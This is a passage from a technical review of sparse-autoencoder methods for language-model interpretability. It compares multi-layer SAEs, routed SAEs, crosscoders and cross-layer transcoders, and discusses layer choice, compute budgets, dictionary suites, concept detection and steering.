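If four replacements each raise the loss by 1.0 on their own and together raise it by 2.5, overinteraction is −1.5. For ordinary SAEs it was large and negative, especially at low $k$. Replacing four layers together therefore did much less damage than the sum of the single-layer results, even though errors carry over from one layer to the next. One likely reason is that each dictionary rewrites the entire stream, so earlier errors matter only through their effect on its input. For ReSAEs at $k$ = 80 and above, overinteraction was much closer to zero, which makes the joint damage easier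 to predict from single-layer tests but not necessarily smaller.

Results on Gemma 2 9B favoured ReSAEs more clearly. Poduval and colleagues replaced four, five or seven layers at $k$ = 160. In sequential replacement, ReSAEs raised the loss by 0.74 to 1.09, about half as much as ordinary SAEs (1.59 to 2.37). With clean inputs, ReSAEs raised it by only 0.03 to 0.06, so most of the increase in loss in the sequential test came from altered inputs, whose effect the affine correction only partly removed.

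ReSAEs also make some questions about a single layer harder to answer. If the French direction enters the stream before layer 6 and stays there, an ordinary dictionary at layer 12 can have a latent for it, but the ReSAE at layer 12 probably won't. To find out whether the information is still available at layer 12, a researcher has to follow the earlier latent through the affine maps.

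## Can one dictionary cover several layers?

One dictionary can cover several layers, and in small models it can reconstruct their activations about as well as separate dictionaries do. It is less certain that its latents follow the model's computation. The three main designs are multi-layer SAEs, which use the same weights at every layer; routed SAEs, which encode one chosen layer per token; and crosscoders, which give each latent its own decoder direction at every layer. Crosscoders and related designs suit circuit analysis best, but a latent that covers several layers can hide intermediate steps in the model's computation.

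### One set of weights for all layers

*Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, by Tim Lawson, Lucy Farnik and colleagues, introduced the multi-layer SAE. They record the residual-stream vector after every block and treat each one as a separate training example, so a 12-layer model provides 12 examples per token. Because all the vectors have the same width, an ordinary TopK SAE can train on the mixture without layer labels. The dictionary has no more parameters than a single-layer SAE with the same number of latents, but training it takes about as much compute as training one such SAE per layer on the same text, because it processes as many vectors.

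Residual vectors get longer with depth, so plain squared error would favour the later layers. Lawson and colleagues minimise FVU instead, and standardise each vector before encoding it. These are averages over all layers, for dictionaries with 64 times as many latents as the vector has entries and 32 active latents per vector:

| Model | FVU | Delta loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.097 | 0.57 |
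| Pythia-410M | 0.081 | 0.41 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.106 | 0.49 |
| GPT-2 Small | 0.093 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.299 | 0.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.210 | 1.48 |

For Pythia-70M, 160M and 410M, they also trained a separate SAE on each layer with the same settings. Each single-layer SAE did best on its own layer, where the multi-layer SAE did about as well. The comparison leaves out the last layer, whose vectors mostly represent the next-token prediction. It also leaves out Gemma 2 2B, where the multi-layer SAE raises the loss by 1.48 even after about 2.5 times as much training. The evidence that sharing weights reduces quality only slightly therefore comes only from small Pythia models.

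### Active at many layers, but rarely on the same token

Lawson and colleagues found that most latents were active at several layers over 10 million tokens. On a single prompt, most were active at only one layer, which could differ from token to token. They had expected that if a feature enters the residual stream and stays there, its latent would switch on at some layer and remain active at later ones.

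To measure this, they treat the layer as a random variable $L$. For latent $j$ on token $t$, the probability of layer $\ell$ is that layer's share of the latent's activation:

$$P(L=\ell \mid t, j) = \frac{f_j(x_t^{\ell})}{\sum_k f_j(x_t^{k})}$$

Suppose one latent is active only at layer 3 on half of its tokens and only at layer 9 on the other half. The variance of $L$ is 0 on each token but 9 over the whole corpus. A second latent is equally active at layers 3 to 9 on every token, so its variance is 4 both on each token and over the corpus. A feature that switches on at one layer and persists through later layers should produce a latent like the second.

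Most real latents were closer to the alternating one. On average, a latent's variance on a single token was only about 1 to 10% of its variance over the corpus. A typical latent's variance over the corpus was 54 to 88% of the total for all latents together, and this share generally grew with model size.

These percentages rule out latents that stay on through most of a model, but they allow for latents that are active over a run of a few layers. An even spread over $n$ neighbouring layers has a variance of $(n^2-1)/12$, which is about 48 for 24 layers. If a latent's corpus variance were that high, 5% of it would be 2.4, about the variance of an even spread over five or six layers. Lawson and colleagues give more direct evidence with heat maps of latent activity for one example prompt.

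A latent can also switch off while the model keeps the information. The model may rotate a feature's direction from layer to layer, so a different latent responds to it. Other features may also crowd out the original latent as the residual vector grows, because only the 32 strongest latents stay active.

Lawson and colleagues tested the rotation explanation with a tuned lens, a linear map (plus a constant) that translates one layer's vectors into the form they take at the last layer. They applied it before encoding and undid it after decoding. If rotation were the full explanation, latents should then have stayed active over more layers. The variance on single tokens rose relative to the corpus variance, but the corpus variance fell to 37–41% of the total, and the overall results changed little. This is a fairly weak test, because a tuned lens is trained to match the model's final predictions,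 which doesn't require aligning individual features.

The tuned lens also had odd effects on delta loss. Delta loss fell to −0.08 for Pythia-160M, so the model predicted text slightly better with the reconstruction than without it, but doubled to 0.83 for Pythia-410M. For Pythia-70M, delta loss improved, but the model's predictions were no closer to the original ones.

If features rotate between layers, the dictionary may contain several latents for one concept. Lawson and colleagues looked for such copies by comparing decoder directions, and found only slightly more similar pairs than among random vectors. This rules out large numbers of near-identical copies, but the comparison would miss a copy whose direction had rotated a long way. On balance, the evidence suggests that information often persists across layers, since the residual streams of neighbouring layers are very similar, but that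 a fixed direction is an unreliable way to follow it.

### A router that picks the layer

Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models*, also share one SAE between layers, but their RouteSAE encodes only one layer's vector for each token:

1. It adds up the residual vectors $x^l$ from all candidate layers.
2. A small learned matrix turns the sum into one score per layer, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities $p_l$.
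3. The router picks the layer $l^*$ with the highest probability and multiplies that layer's vector by $p_{l^*}$.
4. The shared TopK SAE reconstructs the result.

Picking a maximum gives no gradient, but multiplying by the probability does, so the router can learn. The router adds only one row of weights per layer.

Shi and colleagues tested RouteSAE on Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, where it could choose among layers from a quarter to three-quarters of the way through the model. The ordinary SAEs used layer 11. They report that, with 64 active latents, RouteSAE had 22.5% more interpretable latents than the baseline and a 22.3% higher interpretability score, as rated by GPT-4o. Replacing activations with RouteSAE's reconstruction also changed the model's predictions less.

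A baseline that gave every layer equal weight, instead of using a learned router, sometimes found a larger number of interpretable latents than RouteSAE. Its latents scored higher than those of the ordinary SAEs, but lower than RouteSAE's. So a good part of the gain may come from training on several layers, however they are combined. The learned router matters more for the model's predictions, where the baseline did worse than an ordinary TopK SAE.

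The numbers of latents also depend on a fixed cut-off. A latent counted only if its activation exceeded 15 in at least four contexts, which favours methods with larger activations. The crosscoder baseline had only about 200 such latents, compared with over 4,000 for RouteSAE. Shi and colleagues suspect that the cut-off doesn't suit crosscoders, and they had no official code for the baseline. The low count is therefore weak evidence against crosscoders.

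The training loss is also flawed because it measures the error on the vector after multiplication by $p_{l^*}$. At the same relative accuracy, lowering the probability from 0.9 to 0.2 cuts the loss by a factor of about 20. The router can therefore reduce its loss by spreading probability more evenly across layers, or by choosing layers that are easy to reconstruct. Shi and colleagues found that the router gives substantial weight to both shallow and deep layers and took this as a sign that both contribute, but the loss could explain some of that weighting.

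RouteSAE encodes one layer per token and discards the rest, so it can't show whether a feature persists across layers. If a token has a word-level feature that is strongest at layer 5 and a sentence-level feature that is strongest at layer 11, the SAE may capture only one of them clearly. Shi and colleagues describe a soft version that keeps something from every layer by taking a weighted average, but opposite contributions cancel and it is no longer clear which layer a feature came from. They acknowledge that the method isn't yet optimised for finding features that span layers. It could help build a catalogue of features, but it is poorly suited to tracing how one layer affects another.

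### Crosscoders give a latent one direction per layer

Lawson and colleagues first tried joining the vectors from all layers end to end. They gave up on this because a single set of latent activations then describes every layer, which makes it impossible to plot how a latent's activation changes with depth. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, accept that limitation. In return, a latent's direction can change from layer to layer. A crosscoder computes

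$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_l W_{\text{enc}}^l\, x^l + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{x}^l = W_{\text{dec}}^l\, f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}^l$$

Each latent has one activation per token, but it has separate encoder weights and a separate decoder direction $d_i^l$ at every layer. The loss is

$$\sum_l \lVert x^l - \hat{x}^l \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \sum_l \lVert d_i^l \rVert_2$$

so a latent pays a penalty for every layer it writes to.

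A crosscoder can help when a model builds a feature over several layers. Suppose four layers each contain a feature at a strength of 0.5, together with random interference of about the same size. Adding the four readings gives a signal of 2, while interference that is independent across layers grows only to about 1. One latent can then represent the feature at all four layers.

A crosscoder also avoids learning the same feature again at each layer. Lindsey and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which two features persist through five layers and combine into a third feature, which is present at three of them. Separate SAEs for each layer would need 13 latents (5 + 5 + 3), while an ideal crosscoder would need three.

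Lindsey and colleagues tested a crosscoder on the residual stream of an 18-layer model, against 18 separate SAEs. With the same total number of latents, the crosscoder had a much lower loss. But every crosscoder latent has weights at all 18 layers, so it takes about 18 times as much compute to train as an SAE latent. For the same training compute, the separate SAEs were more efficient, by a factor of about two at large budgets. The crosscoder did far better when they counted active latents over the whole model. A feature that persists through all 18 layers then counts 18 times in the SAEs and once in the crosscoder. This comparison is fair for someone who wants a short description of the whole model, but less relevant to someone who studies one layer.

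They also tried restricting each latent to a window of neighbouring layers, hoping to get most of the benefit with less compute. The loss improved steadily as the window grew, with no obvious best size. This fits their observation that the latents mostly peak at one layer and fade gradually on either side.

The decoder directions help explain the multi-layer SAE's results. Most were much more stable across layers than chance would predict, but they still changed substantially, even between layers where the latent remained strong. In a separate experiment, a crosscoder covered the residual stream before an MLP and the MLP's output. Its latents fell into three clear groups: those present only before the MLP, only in its output, and in both. For latents with substantial weight in both, the two directions were only weakly correlated, which suggests that MLPs pass on many features in a new direction.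 A multi-layer SAE would probably miss these matches because it matches features by direction, whereas a crosscoder matches them by the tokens on which they are active.

These results are preliminary, as Lindsey and colleagues say. They have only an informal impression that crosscoder latents are about as interpretable as those of ordinary SAEs.

### From crosscoders to cross-layer transcoders

The basic crosscoder reads from every layer at once, so a latent that helps to reconstruct layer 3 may depend on something the model computes at layer 15. That makes it unsuitable for tracing causes. In the **weakly causal** form, each latent reads from a single layer $k$ and reconstructs only that layer and later ones:

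$$f^k = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}^k\, x^k + b_{\text{enc}}^k), \qquad \hat{x}^l = \sum_{k \le l} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to l} f^k + b_{\text{dec}}^l$$

Lindsey and colleagues found that a weakly causal crosscoder needed three to four times as many latents as the basic version to match it, though it was slightly more efficient for the same compute.

A **cross-layer transcoder** has the same structure but predicts MLP outputs. In *Circuit Tracing*, Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues write it, without biases, as

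$$f^k = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^k\, x^k), \qquad \hat{m}^l = \sum_{k \le l} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to l} f^k$$

where $x^k$ is the residual stream at layer $k$. If the MLPs in layers 4, 5 and 6 all strengthen the feature "this passage is in French", three single-layer transcoders each need a latent for it, and a circuit graph shows a chain of three. A cross-layer transcoder can use one latent that reads at layer 4 and contributes to all three outputs.

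Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on an 18-layer model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest one for the 18-layer model had 10 million latents, with 88 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. When it replaced all the MLPs at once, the model's top prediction stayed the same on 50% of prompts. To exclude easy prompts, they tested only those where the original model was right but less than 80% confident.

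They also compared graphs built from cross-layer and single-layer transcoders, with 10 million latents in total for each. On a prompt about capital cities, the average path from the input to the output had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the single-layer ones. They use two scores to measure how much of a graph consists of latents instead of unexplained reconstruction errors:

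- The **replacement score** is the share of influence on the output that travels all the way from the prompt's tokens through latents alone.
- The **completeness score** is the average share of each node's input that doesn't come directly from errors, with more weight on influential nodes.

On another example prompt, the replacement score was 0.61 for the cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 for the single-layer ones, while completeness was almost equal, at 0.80 and 0.78. Shorter paths probably explain some of this pattern, since they have fewer points where errors can enter.

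### Training them in practice

The main obstacle to covering many layers with one dictionary is the number of parameters. A cross-layer transcoder needs a decoder matrix from each layer to itself and to every later layer, or $L(L+1)/2$ matrices for $L$ layers. With a fixed number of latents per layer, doubling the depth roughly quadruples the number of parameters. A crosscoder with a fixed total number of latents grows only in proportion to the number of layers, but deeper models usually need more latents.

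McDougall and colleagues faced this problem in Gemma Scope 2. They computed only with the active latents, so compute grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers. This didn't make the decoders smaller, so they split the weights across many devices. Even so, they trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models, which have 270 million and 1 billion parameters. For all five model sizes, they trained weakly causal crosscoders on four layers, at about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the model's depth.

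To save training time, they start each multi-layer model from finished single-layer dictionaries. Simply joining these dictionaries gave many latents for the same concept at different layers, so they now select latents layer by layer, starting with the earliest. Each time they select a latent, they exclude the most similar latents in later layers, measuring similarity by the dot product of the earlier latent's decoder direction and the later latent's encoder weights. Training then starts with a high L0 and lowers it to the target over 50,000 steps.

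In one crosscoder, the decoder directions were still fairly similar to their starting values at the end of training. McDougall and colleagues conclude that single-layer latents are a good approximation to what the multi-layer model needs, but the similarity may also mean that training doesn't move the directions far from any starting point.

The method for removing duplicates may also remove latents that aren't duplicates. Between two transcoder latents, the same dot product also measures how strongly the earlier one activates the later one. A high value can therefore mean that both stand for "Copenhagen", or that a "Copenhagen" latent activates a separate "Denmark" latent. In the second case, removing the "Denmark" latent would delete a real step in the computation before training begins. Training could restore it, but McDougall and colleagues don't test for this.

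They find, like Ameisen and colleagues, that cross-layer transcoders give sparser circuit graphs than single-layer ones. On a prompt about a made-up "National Data Authority", the cross-layer version needed fewer latents to account for any given share of the influence on the output. Adding a skip path, as in skip transcoders, improved both kinds of transcoder.

### Sharing out active latents across layers

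A cross-layer transcoder must also divide its active latents between layers. A plain TopK version gives each layer the same number, although some layers are much harder to reconstruct than others. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, published in November, instead rank all of a token's latents together and keep the top $K$, wherever they are. The score for latent $i$ at layer $k$ is

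$$s_i^k = \max(z_i^k, 0)\; \big\lVert [\,d_i^{k \to k};\, d_i^{k \to k+1};\, \ldots;\, d_i^{k \to L}\,] \big\rVert_2$$

where $z_i^k$ is its value before the activation function and the second factor is the length of all its decoder directions joined end to end. This fixes the total for each token but lets training decide how to divide it.

They trained four versions on Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, with 32,768 latents per layer. BatchTopK shares one budget between all tokens in a batch as well as between layers:

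| Method | L0, all layers | FVU | Dead latents | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 41.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| TopK within each layer | 360 | 27.6% | 3.0% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| BatchTopK across layers | 289 | 29.0% | – | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| TopK across layers | 360 | 27.1% | 3.2% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

The two TopK versions give the most informative comparison because they differ only in how they allocate latents. Sharing the budget lowers FVU by about half a percentage point and raises the replacement score by 0.04. The scores are averages over 100 prompts, without error bars. The JumpReLU version is a weaker baseline, since 41% of its latents were dead and Zhuo and colleagues found it very sensitive to its penalty coefficient. BatchTopK reached an FVU of 27.0% in training but did worse afterwards, because fixed thresholds then replace the shared budget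 and are too high for rare latents.

With 10 latents in every layer, FVU was 5–12% in the first few layers, over 40% in layers 15 to 19 and under 4% in the last layer. The shared budget moved latents towards the middle layers, where FVU was highest. Layer 16 received the most, 14.4 per token, and layer 36 received 0.9. Reconstruction improved in 27 layers and got worse by up to 2.2 points in the last nine. Someone who mainly wants to study late layers may therefore prefer equal budgets.

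Some of this shift may come from the score. A latent at layer 1 has 36 decoder directions, while one at layer 36 has only one. If every direction has length 1, concatenating each latent's directions gives vectors of length 6 and 1, so the early latent ranks higher at the same pre-activation. This favours early layers regardless of how difficult they are, though it could be reasonable because the early latent also contributes more to the reconstruction.

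A fixed number of active latents also makes training faster. Zhuo and colleagues report a 2.9-fold speed-up per step on 128 GPUs. A factor of 1.9 came from dividing the weights between GPUs differently, and the rest came from computing only with active latents. Doubling the total number of latents lowered FVU by about 11%, and doubling the number of active latents lowered it by about 9%.

### One latent, two features

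A latent in a multi-layer SAE may combine features that are separate in the model if they use nearly the same direction at different depths. If a latent is active at layer 3 on one token and at layer 9 on another, it could represent one feature that appears at different layers or two features that share a direction. The variance measure can't distinguish these cases, but a researcher could investigate by comparing the texts that activate the latent at each layer.

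A crosscoder can merge features that occur together into one latent. If the model nearly always derives "Denmark" from "Copenhagen" in the training text, one latent can write the "Copenhagen" direction at early layers and add the "Denmark" direction at later ones. The latent's direction would then appear to drift across layers, although the model had computed a second feature. The drift that Lindsey and colleagues observed could therefore come from features that rotate between layers, merged features or both. Text that mentions Denmark without Copenhagen would help to tell these apart, because a merged latent should respond poorly to it.

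### Skipped steps

For circuit analysis, a more serious problem is that a latent can bypass a step the model takes. Suppose the MLP in layer 5 converts "Copenhagen" into "Denmark", and the MLP in layer 9 converts "Denmark" into "krone". A faithful transcoder has one latent for each step. A cross-layer transcoder can instead use a single latent at layer 5 that contributes "Denmark" to layer 5's output and "krone" directly to layer 9's. It reconstructs both outputs correctly, but the graph shows no link from "Denmark" to "krone".

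The usual sparsity penalties favor this shortcut. Ameisen and colleagues join a latent's decoder directions into one vector and base their penalty on its length. Two latents with one direction of length 1 each have a combined length of 2, while one latent with both directions has a length of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.4$. With $N$ layers, the lengths are $N$ and $\sqrt{N}$. Methods that count only active latents, such as TopK, don't penalize the extra decoder direction at all. The crosscoder penalty of Lindsey and colleagues adds up the lengths layer by layer, which removes the advantage of putting the directions in one latent, but it doesn't push the transcoder to include the intermediate step.

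*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows that a cross-layer transcoder can match a model's behaviour but misrepresent how the model produces it. In a small model that computes a Boolean function by a known method, the transcoder can rewrite a circuit with several steps as a sum of one-step circuits. Such shortcuts are easy in a toy model with few possible inputs, so the result does not show how common they are in language models.

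Real models show signs of the same thing. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", single-layer transcoders gave a path of seven "Copenhagen" latents, which the cross-layer version collapsed into latents at layer 1. That makes the graph much easier to read. But in the single-layer graph, "Copenhagen" latents also activated a "Denmark" latent, and the two kinds then reinforced each other. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this interaction. Ameisen and colleagues note that if the interaction also occurs in the original model, the cross-layer transcoder is unfaithful here.

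The allocation in Qwen3-8B is also consistent with shortcuts. Layer 3 received 13.8 latents per token although it is easy to reconstruct, and the last layers received few although most are harder to reconstruct. Zhuo and colleagues suggest that early latents can write to all later layers with little extra overhead. Features that really persist across layers would produce a similar pattern, so this is only indirect evidence.

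The most direct tests on a language model are interventions. Ameisen and colleagues removed latents one at a time and compared the effect on later latents with the influence the graph predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72, high enough to make the graphs a useful source of hypotheses. They also made the same change in the original model and in the version built from the transcoder. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The differences grew over further layers, especially in the size of the effects, and the match was slightly worse with larger dictionaries. The long-range links that cross-layer latents add therefore need more checking than links between neighbouring layers.

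The replacement score measures how much influence avoids reconstruction errors, so a higher score doesn't show that the cross-layer graph is faithful to the model. A graph that skips a step has fewer places where errors can enter, so it could score higher because it left the step out. A better check is to build a second graph for the same prompt with single-layer transcoders and look for intermediate latents that the cross-layer graph lacks. One can then suppress the direction for "Denmark" in the original model after layer 5. If "krone" becomes less likely, the model depends on the step that the cross-layer graph left out.

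## Which sites should be chosen for a given purpose and budget?

A residual-stream dictionary at one or a few layers, from the middle of the model to shortly before the end, is a sensible default for detecting a concept or steering a model. Tracing a circuit requires dictionaries at every layer, and studying an attention head requires one trained on $z$ in that head's layer. These choices of site are fairly well justified, but the choice of layer often rests on convention because few researchers compare layers first.

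### One layer of the residual stream

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three SAEs halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic production model. The SAEs have about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. The paper gives three reasons for the site:

- The residual stream is smaller than the MLP layer, which makes an SAE cheaper to train and run.
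- In theory, the residual stream reduces the problem of cross-layer superposition.
- The middle layer seemed likely to contain interesting, abstract features.

The first reason favors the residual stream over the hidden neurons, but not over the MLP output, which is just as wide. The second is only partly right, since a dictionary trained halfway through the model can't capture what later layers add to a feature. The third is an expectation that the paper supports with earlier research rather than a comparison between layers in Claude.

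Training at a single site leaves more of the budget for a wider dictionary. The largest SAE has latents as specific as one for the Golden Gate Bridge. But about 65% of its latents were dead, compared with 2% in the smallest, so it has roughly 12 million live ones.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* describes an SAE with 16 million latents, trained five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. The aim was a layer near the end that has many features but isn't yet specialised for predicting the next token. This choice has some evidence behind it, from a sweep over the layers of GPT-2 Small with 32,768 latents and 32 active per token:

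- In earlier layers, simple token patterns explained the latents better.
- In later layers, single latents were better at predicting known properties of the text, such as its sentiment or language. Removing a latent there also changed the scores of fewer output tokens.
- Inserting the reconstruction did more damage to the model's predictions the later the layer.
- In early tests, dictionaries for the last layer seemed qualitatively worse than those for layer 8.

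No layer was best at everything. The researchers chose layer 8 for GPT-2 Small, which they describe as three-quarters of the way through, and went a little deeper in GPT-4. They compared layers only in GPT-2 Small, so the choice for GPT-4 is an extrapolation.

The interpretability company Goodfire trained an SAE on layer 19 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) explains the choice of training data at length but gives no reason for the layer. The company has since released SAEs for layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B (80 layers), layer 37 of DeepSeek-R1 (61 layers) and layer 15 of gpt-oss-20b (24 layers). All four choices fall between 59% and 63% of the model's depth. Goodfire seems to be following a rule of thumb, although it may have run comparisons that it hasn't published.

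### Every layer and sublayer

Gemma Scope shows how much compute and storage full coverage requires. Lieberum and colleagues trained more than 400 SAEs for the main release, or over 2,000 counting the different sparsity levels. Together they have more than 30 million latents and hundreds of billions of parameters. Training them took over 20% as much compute as training GPT-3, and the stored activations filled about 20 pebibytes (PiB) of disk.

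Nearly all of the SAEs in the main release come from covering every layer of the 2B and 9B models at three sites. The two models have 68 layers in total, and training two dictionary sizes at each site in every layer produces 408 SAEs.

Storage is a large part of the cost. For one site in one layer of the 9B model, the activations for 8 billion tokens take up about 100 tebibytes. Lieberum and colleagues still preferred to store them, because keeping activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as regenerating them. They recommend generating activations during training if disk space is short or if all the training settings are known in advance.

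Gemma Scope's main argument for training a comprehensive suite is that it is essential for circuit analysis. But Gemma Scope doesn't cover all sites equally. Dictionaries with more than 131,000 latents exist only for the residual stream, at one to three layers per model. The 27B model has only residual-stream SAEs, at layers 10, 22 and 34 of 46.

### Basic coverage everywhere, more at four depths

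McDougall and colleagues applied this compromise systematically in Gemma Scope 2. In every layer of five Gemma 3 models, they trained SAEs at all three sites with about 16,000 and 256,000 latents at two sparsity levels, for a total of 12 per layer. At about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of each model's depth, they varied dictionary size and sparsity more finely, training 30 SAEs in each of those layers. Only the residual stream has dictionaries with a million latents.

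The basic set is already wide, at 256,000 latents. The four depths mostly add choice, but they also include repeated runs with different random seeds for one combination of settings. These runs could show how well two dictionaries for the same layer match, a control that studies of neighbouring layers have lacked.

In the instructions for the 4B release, McDougall and colleagues recommend the four-depth sets for everything except full circuit analysis. They suggest 64,000 or 256,000 latents and an L0 of 30 to 60 for most purposes.

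The four depths leave wide gaps. In the 27B model they are layers 16, 31, 40 and 53, so 15 blocks separate the first two. If a feature is absent at layer 16 but present at layer 31, any of the 30 sublayers in those blocks could have written it.

### What the newest suites cover

*Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) covers every layer of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, but only the residual stream. Even so, it contains 544 SAEs, because most of the models are deep and each layer has two. Covering three sites per layer would have required 1,632. For the mixture-of-experts models, in which each token uses only part of the MLP parameters, the suite includes dictionaries 64 times as wide as the residual stream, compared with 16 times for the other models.

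*Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* is a smaller, single-purpose project with one SAE for each of the model's 64 layers, trained on 110 million tokens of code. The SAEs are used to select latents for training a draft model, a small model that proposes tokens for the larger one to check.

| Suite | Sites in every layer | Latents per dictionary | Extras at selected layers |
|---|---|---|---|
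| Gemma Scope | Residual stream, MLP output, $z$ | 16,000 and 65,000 or 131,000 | Residual SAEs with up to 1 million latents |
| Llama Scope | Residual stream, MLP output, attention output, plus transcoders | 32,000 and 128,000 | None |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Residual stream, MLP output, $z$, plus transcoders | 16,000 and 256,000 | Residual SAEs with up to 1 million latents, crosscoders |
| Qwen-Scope | Residual stream | 32,000 to 128,000 | None |
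| Qwen3.8-27B-Scope | One site | 41,000 | None |

For someone who doesn't want to train dictionaries, the available suites may determine which site to use. Anyone who wants to know what a particular head or MLP contributes can start from existing dictionaries for Gemma or Llama, but Qwen-Scope has none for those sites.

### A budget for GPT-2 Small

Suppose every dictionary for GPT-2 Small has 24,576 latents, as most of those that Kissane and colleagues trained do. An encoder or decoder matrix then has 768 × 24,576 ≈ 18.9 million entries. The biases are negligible, so the cost of each strategy depends on how many such matrices it needs:

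| Strategy | Matrices | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| One SAE, at one layer or shared by all of them | 2 | 38 million |
| One SAE per layer at one site | 24 | 453 million |
| One crosscoder over 12 layers, 24,576 latents in total | 24 | 453 million |
| One SAE per layer at three sites | 72 | 1.36 billion |
| Cross-layer transcoder, 24,576 latents per layer | 90 | 1.70 billion |

In GPT-2 Small, the cross-layer transcoder needs 12 encoders and $12 \times 13/2 = 78$ decoders, which makes it only 25% larger than the full set of SAEs. The gap widens with depth. For a model with 36 layers of equal width, SAEs at three sites per layer need 216 matrices, while a cross-layer transcoder needs 702.

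A shared SAE still has to process 12 vectors per token, so parameter count alone doesn't determine the resources it needs. Storing 32-bit activations from all 36 sites takes about 100 TiB per billion tokens.

The same 1.36 billion parameters could instead go into one SAE with about 885,000 latents at a single site. Both options need roughly the same compute to train on the same number of tokens. The wide SAE is more likely to have a latent for a rare concept, while the 36 narrower ones can show where in the model a common concept appears.

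### Detecting a concept

The residual stream is the natural place to check whether information is available. Which layer to use is an empirical question, and *Qwen-Scope* has some of the clearest evidence, from a test on toxic text in 13 languages. The method is simple:

1. For each latent, find the share of 2,000 toxic texts and the share of 2,000 clean texts in which it activates on at least one token.
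2. Subtract the second share from the first to get the latent's gap, $\Delta$.
3. Keep the latents with the largest gaps in a layer, from one to ten of them.
4. Label a new text toxic if any of these latents activates anywhere in it.

On 1,000 new English texts, the best layer reached an F1 score above 0.90 in both Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B. The best layers were in a fairly narrow band in the middle to late part of each model. Using more than a very small number of latents made little difference.

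The Qwen Team also proposes a way to choose the layer before testing, which is to take the one that contains the latent with the largest gap. The chosen layer was usually the best or close to it. This isn't surprising, because with equal numbers of toxic and clean texts, a detector that uses one latent has an accuracy of

$$\frac{1 + \Delta}{2}$$

If a latent activates in 80% of toxic texts and 5% of clean ones, the gap is 0.75 and the accuracy is 87.5%. The rule therefore picks the layer whose best latent classified the discovery texts most accurately. This is ordinary model selection and works for any concept with labelled examples, as long as dictionaries exist for several layers. It also needs few labels, since a tenth of the discovery data preserved about 99% of the performance.

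Using the best latent from each of several layers helped most where a single layer's signal was weak, as in some of the harder languages. The middle layers look most promising for a detector that has to work across languages, because the sets of toxic latents found in different languages overlapped most there. Latents found with English text transferred well to Russian and French but much less well to Amharic.

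The evidence covers only one concept and one site, so it can't show whether MLP or attention dictionaries would do better. The toxicity experiments also lack a comparison with a linear classifier trained directly on the residual vectors. Someone who only needs a detector should try such a classifier first, because it doesn't need a dictionary.

Other sources agree that the best layer depends on the task. In the GPT-2 Small sweep, later layers did better on the property tests. McGrath, Balsam and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*, expect classification to work best with wide SAEs either early or late in the model, depending on the task, but they don't show results by layer. The SAEBench probing scores that Ye and colleagues report come from one middle layer per model, so they can't be used to compare layers.

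### Steering

To steer a model with a latent, one usually adds its decoder direction $d$ to the residual stream $h$ while the model runs:

$$h' = h + \alpha d$$

A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the concept and a negative one suppresses it. Adding the direction to the MLP output has the same effect as adding it to the residual stream just after the MLP, because the model adds the MLP output to the residual stream. The choice of site therefore affects this kind of steering only by determining which directions the dictionary contains.

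How much of a feature is removed by zeroing a latent depends on the site. Suppose an MLP adds 1 to a feature that already has a strength of 3. Zeroing the latent in the MLP dictionary leaves the 3 in place, while zeroing a matching residual latent after the MLP could remove all 4.

From practical experience rather than a published comparison, McGrath and colleagues report that steering works better with narrower and sparser SAEs than people usually train, and they favour layers around the middle of the model. Arad and colleagues' output scores suggest later layers, since the latents that strongly affected specific output tokens were mostly in the last third of Gemma 2.

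The two may be measuring different things. Promoting the word "hair" takes only a direction that the output layer reads, so a late layer is ideal. Making a model talk like a pirate affects vocabulary, grammar and imagery, so it probably requires steering at an earlier layer, where the layers that follow can still process the change.

An intervention can also come too early. Goodfire noticed that some latents were easy to steer with, while others that looked similar had little or no effect. The company conjectures that some features are spread over several layers, so a change at layer 19 reaches only part of them. For example, if layers up to 19 write 0.4 of a feature and later layers independently add 0.6, removing the latent at layer 19 leaves the other 0.6 intact. Intervening at a later layer would remove more of the feature but leave fewer layers to respond to the change. This trade-off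 may be why so many people steer from slightly past the middle of the model, though nobody cited here has shown that it is the best compromise.

Examples in *Qwen-Scope* show that residual latents can be useful for steering, but they provide little evidence about which layers to use. Suppressing one latent for Chinese stopped a model from slipping into Chinese in an English answer, and strengthening another moved a story towards classical Chinese.

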